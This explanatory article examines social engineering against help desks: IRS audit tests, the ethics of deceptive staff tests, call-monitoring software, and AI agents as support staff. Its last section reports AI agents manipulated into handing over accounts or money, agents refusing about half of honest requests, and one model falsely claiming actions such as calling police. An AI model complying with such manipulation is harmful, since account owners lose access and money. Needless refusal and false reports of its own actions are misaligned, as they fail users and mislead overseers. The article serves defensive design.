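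The IRS has an unusually long public record of such tests. *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) was the second of three reports by the agency's official auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). SC Magazine's *Audit* gives the result from that report, and Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007) gives the rate from the first test.

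| Test | Staff who complied |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 71% |
| Reported in 2005 | 35 of 100 |
| Reported in 2007 | 61 of 102 |

The rate halved and then rose most of the way back. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the rise, but the auditors called different people each time, and changes in the callers or the agency's work may have mattered as much as training. If the tests had stopped in 2005, the agency could have claimed a lasting success. The rates also don't apply directly to help-desk workers, whose job includes checking callers, because the people tested were ordinary employees who received a call from a supposed technician.

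Vendors usually report better results, but their figures are less trustworthy. KnowBe4, which sells training, reported in 2025 that the share of staff who fell for its simulated phishing emails dropped from 33.1 per cent to 4.1 per cent after a year of training and tests. It did not compare them with an untrained group. Customers who stay for a year may also differ from those who leave, and a vendor or its customer can lower the rate by choosing messages that are easier to recognise as fake. Figures for simulated calls can have the same weaknesses, and may also rely on small samples and unclear definitions of failure. For example, one tester may count disclosing an employee number as a failure, while another counts only a completed reset.

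Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41 per cent of security chiefs had seen a social engineering attempt that involved a phone call to an employee in the past year. This is the share of organisations that noticed at least one attempt. It doesn't show how many calls succeeded or, despite the headline, that each one involved AI.

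### What a fair trial would measure

A fair trial would randomly assign rules to whole help-desk teams, not individual workers, because teammates talk to each other. Testers who didn't know which rule a team was using would make comparable calls to every team. Some would play impostors, and others honest users with awkward problems, such as a lost phone and an out-of-date contact number.

The honest callers matter because a desk that refuses everyone would get a perfect score against impostors. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle passwords, offers a good model. It records whether an agent leaks a password to a false site, but also whether the agent goes on to log in through the genuine site, and whether it wrongly refuses any of 192 legitimate requests. A trial of a help desk could similarly record:

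- how often an impostor gained control of an account
- how often an honest user regained access, and how long it took
- whether the worker completed the required check
- whether anyone reported the failed attempts.

Such a trial would need about 140 calls under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 35 to 20 per cent at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a fall from 4 to 2 per cent would take more than 1,100 calls under each rule. Both numbers would be higher if several calls went to the same team, because those calls aren't fully independent. A small test can easily make a desk look safer than it is, since a desk that stops all of 50 test calls could still have a true failure rate of almost 6 per cent.

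Most companies can't run a trial that large, but several could share one through an industry body. A single company can more cheaply test whether its software allows a reset when the check hasn't been completed. One successful attempt is enough to show that it does, even if workers are usually careful.

### The ethics of deceiving one's own staff

Employees can't easily refuse a test they don't know about, and the employer deceiving them also pays their wages. In December 2020 GoDaddy, an American internet company, sent staff a simulated phishing email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. It apologised after a public outcry. An employer, unlike a criminal, needs its staff to trust it afterwards, even though defenders of such tests are right that criminals would use the same lure.

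Psychologists also have to decide when they may deceive the people they test. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it, no effective alternative exists, and the researchers don't expect it to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. The code also requires them to explain the deception to participants as early as feasible. A test of whether workers complete a call-back can meet this standard without stories about bonuses, redundancies or sick children, because workers should follow the call-back rule whatever the story.

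Matt Linton, a security manager at Google, argued in 2024 that companies should replace surprise phishing tests with announced exercises, much like modern fire drills. An announced exercise lets people practise refusing and reporting without humiliation. It can't measure how often they would be deceived on an ordinary day, so a company that needs that figure still has to run surprise tests.

A reasonable compromise is to tell all staff, and their union if they have one, that test calls take place throughout the year. This may lower the measured failure rate by making workers more cautious, but the caution also protects against real attacks for as long as the tests continue. Managers should see results for teams, not named individuals. A worker who could lose a bonus for failing a test is safest turning away every difficult caller, including honest ones.

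### Software that listens during the call

*Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation* (Townsend, 2026) reports that companies are adopting software that monitors live conversations for manipulation, partly because there is little evidence that awareness training works. Such software isn't affected by fatigue or by worry that interrupting is rude. Research on such tools is somewhat encouraging, but most of it uses invented conversations.

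Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested five AI models on 300 written conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. The models read each conversation in stages and could let it continue, advise a check, warn the user or stop it. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, intervened in 96.3 per cent of scams, each time before the harmful request arrived, and in only 1 of the 60 honest conversations. The worst never intervened, and another, Llama 3.1 8B, intervened in 24 per cent of scams but also in 32 per cent of honest conversations.

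Claude often gave the wrong reason for intervening. When the contact had no real control over the property, Claude intervened in 51 of 60 cases but correctly identified the problem at that point in only 16. This may not matter much on a help desk, where a call-back is the right response to almost any doubt about the caller.

False alarms matter more, because if 1 call in 10,000 is fraudulent and the software performs as Claude did, only about 1 alert in 174 will concern a real fraud. The test also had too few honest conversations to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 5 per cent. Its scammers followed fixed scripts, whereas a real attacker would change approach after an interruption.

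Phone calls leave little time for a warning. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could predict a scammer's next move, using 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls. The scammer spoke only about six times per call. The best systems were good at predicting attempts to collect personal information but much worse at predicting demands for money, which were rare. All the calls were scams, so the study couldn't measure how often such software would wrongly flag an honest caller. *One Size Fits All* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models missed many phone scams and could be misled by altered wording.

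A help desk that calls back before every reset already has a stronger check than an alert from the software. Employees who get calls from a fake IT department don't have that protection and need the software more, but it may help them least, because attackers can call personal phones, which the company can't monitor. Recording calls also raises privacy problems, and some places, including California, generally require everyone on a confidential call to consent. The software is probably most useful on company phone lines, where an alert can remind employees to hang up and call back. The absence of an alert should never count as proof that a caller is genuine.

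### AI agents as help-desk staff

An AI agent can answer requests at any hour, without fear of an angry executive or pressure to clear a queue. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta designed it to replace human agents for routine account recovery.

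Within weeks, attackers were asking Meta's support AI to email them reset links for other people's accounts, and it complied. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the abuse began around 17 April and lasted until early June, and that Meta notified 20,225 people. *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (Europa Press, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by The New York Times, that put the total at 34,000. The attackers could get into an account only if its owner had not turned on multi-factor sign-in.

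Whittaker describes this as tricking the chatbot. Meta says the assistant worked as intended and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If Meta is right, making the assistant better at conversation would not have fixed the fault. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Meta disabled the tool and promised to enforce the address check before any reset once the tool relaunched. That would be a rule that no operator, human or machine, could waive.

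Meta also defends AI support by saying that such programs helped 30 per cent more users in the United States and Canada recover hacked accounts last year. Fewer lockouts benefit users, but the figure is Meta's own and covers the year before this assistant launched. One fault in an automated support desk can also affect thousands of accounts before anybody notices.

AI agents can also fail through conversation alone, without a fault in the code around them. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of simulated people's payments, messages and passwords, and had an AI attacker try to talk them into sending money or revealing information. On the Chinese tasks, the attacks' success rate ranged from 16.9 per cent against GPT-6 to 84.3 per cent against the small model Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, where GPT-6 was not tested, it ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 per cent. Models released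 since then may do better.

On the Chinese tasks, agents verified on average about 14.5 per cent of the attacker's claims that they could have checked, and no model reached a third. Attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where agents could no longer contact anyone to check. He et al. conclude that access to such contacts is the main defence. That is plausible, but the attacker also knew far more about the victim at that level, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

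Some agents with low attack rates also refused honest users. The researchers tested honest requests that the agents could have confirmed, and GPT-5.4 refused about half of them, with or without safety instructions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded (Chinese tasks) | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 38.8% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 45% |
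| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 55% |

A help desk that turned away half of its honest callers would need people to handle the complaints. Training that rewarded the model for checking claims gave a better balance between stopping attackers and helping honest callers, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded.

Agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such false claims on the Chinese tasks. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's word that it has called Dana back, and should use the phone system's record of the call instead.

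Appeals to an earlier promise can also work on agents. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had one agent ask another to go beyond what its user had authorised. Both versions of the conversation contained the same limited agreement to help, but when the first agent cited it as a reason to comply, the share of unauthorised requests by the second rose from 43.3 to 96.7 per cent. The test used one very small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Boots also points out that proving someone's identity doesn't prove that they may have what they ask for, so an agent that correctly identifies Dana must still refuse her administrator rights.

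Agents can rely on a poor check even when they refuse a request. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which two agents rejected a message from someone who claimed that their owner's account on the chat service Discord had been compromised. But they confirmed their decision by asking that same account, much as some office workers had asked a suspicious caller whether the request was safe. They also dismissed every other proof the person offered, so a real owner who had lost the account might have been unable to regain access.

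In the safest design, the agent handles the conversation and ordinary software decides whether to reset the account. The agent can find out what Dana needs and explain the steps, but a separate program sends the code to her contact on record and resets the account only when the right code comes back. The program never accepts a new address from the conversation. An attacker who fully persuades the agent gains very little, as long as the agent has no other way to change the account.

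Some honest users will have no working contact on record, and the program will refuse them too. The company needs staff to handle these cases, but *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), which introduces a test of customer-service agents, points out that such systems often lack a clear way to escalate a case, require approval or undo a mistake. Attackers will also learn to ask for a person. The staff will then receive fewer calls, but a larger share will be fraudulent, so they need the strictest checks and the most time.
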